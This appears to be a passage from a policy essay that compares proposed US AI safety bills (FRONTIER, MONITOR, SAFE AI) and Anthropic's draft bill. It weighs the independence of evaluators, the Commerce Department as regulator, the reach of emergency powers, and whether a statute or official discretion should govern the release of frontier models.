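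Private evaluators would be less exposed to White House influence but more dependent on the companies that pay them. Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico obtained in October, would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators who hoped to be hired again would still have an incentive to please the developer. Having an official assign evaluators to companies would remove that incentive, but the official could then hand out assignments as favours.

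### Three bills in Congress

Lawmakers have put several of these designs into bills. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It grew out of a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages, which Trahan said she supported because of Mythos's hacking abilities. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows that the House sent the bill to committee. Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte as a formal sponsor.

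The other two are newer. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on December 2, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. The comparison below draws on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
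| Control over release | Government can block a dangerous model | Developer needs approval before release | Model must meet government standards; the commerce secretary can block it |
| Party support | Democratic | Democratic | Both parties |

All three bills would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. That is a change from July, when one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors praised it for replacing a patchwork of state rules. None of the bills is law, and any that Congress does not pass by early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced in the new Congress.

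The July text of the FRONTIER Act tied its strongest power to a severe hazard. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development or release if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, describes fines of up to $1 million per violation per day and a licensing system for the independent verifiers. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that Congress's auditors would report yearly on whether the verifiers were still independent of the companies. This is a sensible check on capture, though the auditors could not fix the problems they reported.

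MONITOR would create a full licensing system, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. A licence with published conditions would be clearly better than an official's phone call. But every release would need an official's signature, so companies would have more to gain from officials' favour unless the conditions left officials little discretion.

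The SAFE AI Act would go furthest on safety. Besides testing models before companies use them internally, officials could limit how fast a developer's models improve and require human oversight of AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended harm their models cause to others. The sponsors promise strong oversight and due process (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The limits on speed are closely tied to the danger of losing control of AI, but there is no agreed way to measure how fast models improve, so officials would have wide discretion over which developer had to slow down.

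A bigger problem is that the bill would give the commerce secretary emergency power almost at once, while most other measures would start after 18 months. In the meantime, the secretary could stop a model before the standards meant to guide that decision exist. The drafters could shorten the gap or require the secretary to publish reasons from the first day.

Placing the regulator in Commerce also provides only weak separation, since the same department licenses Nvidia's exports and negotiated the government's stake in Intel. A new law would not necessarily remove existing sources of leverage. Unless Congress also barred officials from using export controls to review models sold domestically, a secretary who disliked the new procedure could send another letter.

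Anthropic's draft shows the danger of narrowing official power too far. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through certain causes such as a cyberattack. On the public evidence, the June bypass would not have met that standard. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, says the draft would arguably make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic calls its proposals sensible, and a high threshold does protect companies from arbitrary orders, but officials would often have to wait until the danger was close.

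### Whether to have a gate at all

Supporters of discretion argue that AI moves too fast for statutes. The 18-month delay in the SAFE AI Act supports their argument. While all three bills were still at an early stage, the White House also decided to give frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, as reported in December. If Congress had listed dangerous abilities in 2024, the list would also have missed much of what Mythos could do.

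The need for speed justifies acting before all the facts are in, but not open-ended control. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, and it normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause. Under a similar rule for AI models, the Commerce Department could have acted just as quickly on June 12, but officials would have had to justify the last four of the 18 days that the controls on Fable lasted.

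Others want Congress to replace discretion with a licensing statute or something close to it. The Institute for Law & AI has urged legislation as soon as possible. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on June 26, complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval. A statute could set those requirements, but only once someone can write the tests. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that a similar plan from OpenAI relied on evaluation methods that do not exist yet. Until those methods exist, a statute would move the discretion from the White House to whoever designs the tests.

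A statute can also grant more discretion than it removes. The Ban Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and two House Democrats are promoting, would require permits for work on "advanced" AI and let the secretary of a new department decide what counts as advanced (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*). Its supporters would say that a fixed definition would soon become outdated.

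A third group distrusts both approaches because each lets the government and the largest companies decide who gets advanced AI. Just Security's article makes this argument about the June order, which directs officials to design the framework with AI developers and mentions no one else. The leading companies could then become the government's "trusted partners" and use that status to keep smaller rivals out. Large companies may prefer this to a general law, since they are confident they will have access to officials. According to the article, making the system mandatory probably would not help, because it would only entrench the same advantages.

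The FRONTIER Act's supporters answer that its duties grow with a developer's spending on AI research, so smaller companies would face less paperwork. That addresses compliance costs but not early access to restricted models. Published criteria like De Mooy's would help small companies more with access. Exempting smaller developers also weakens safety oversight. Z.ai's GLM 5.2, the Chinese model released while Fable was offline, suggests that a developer outside the leading companies may still release a model that officials would have wanted to test.
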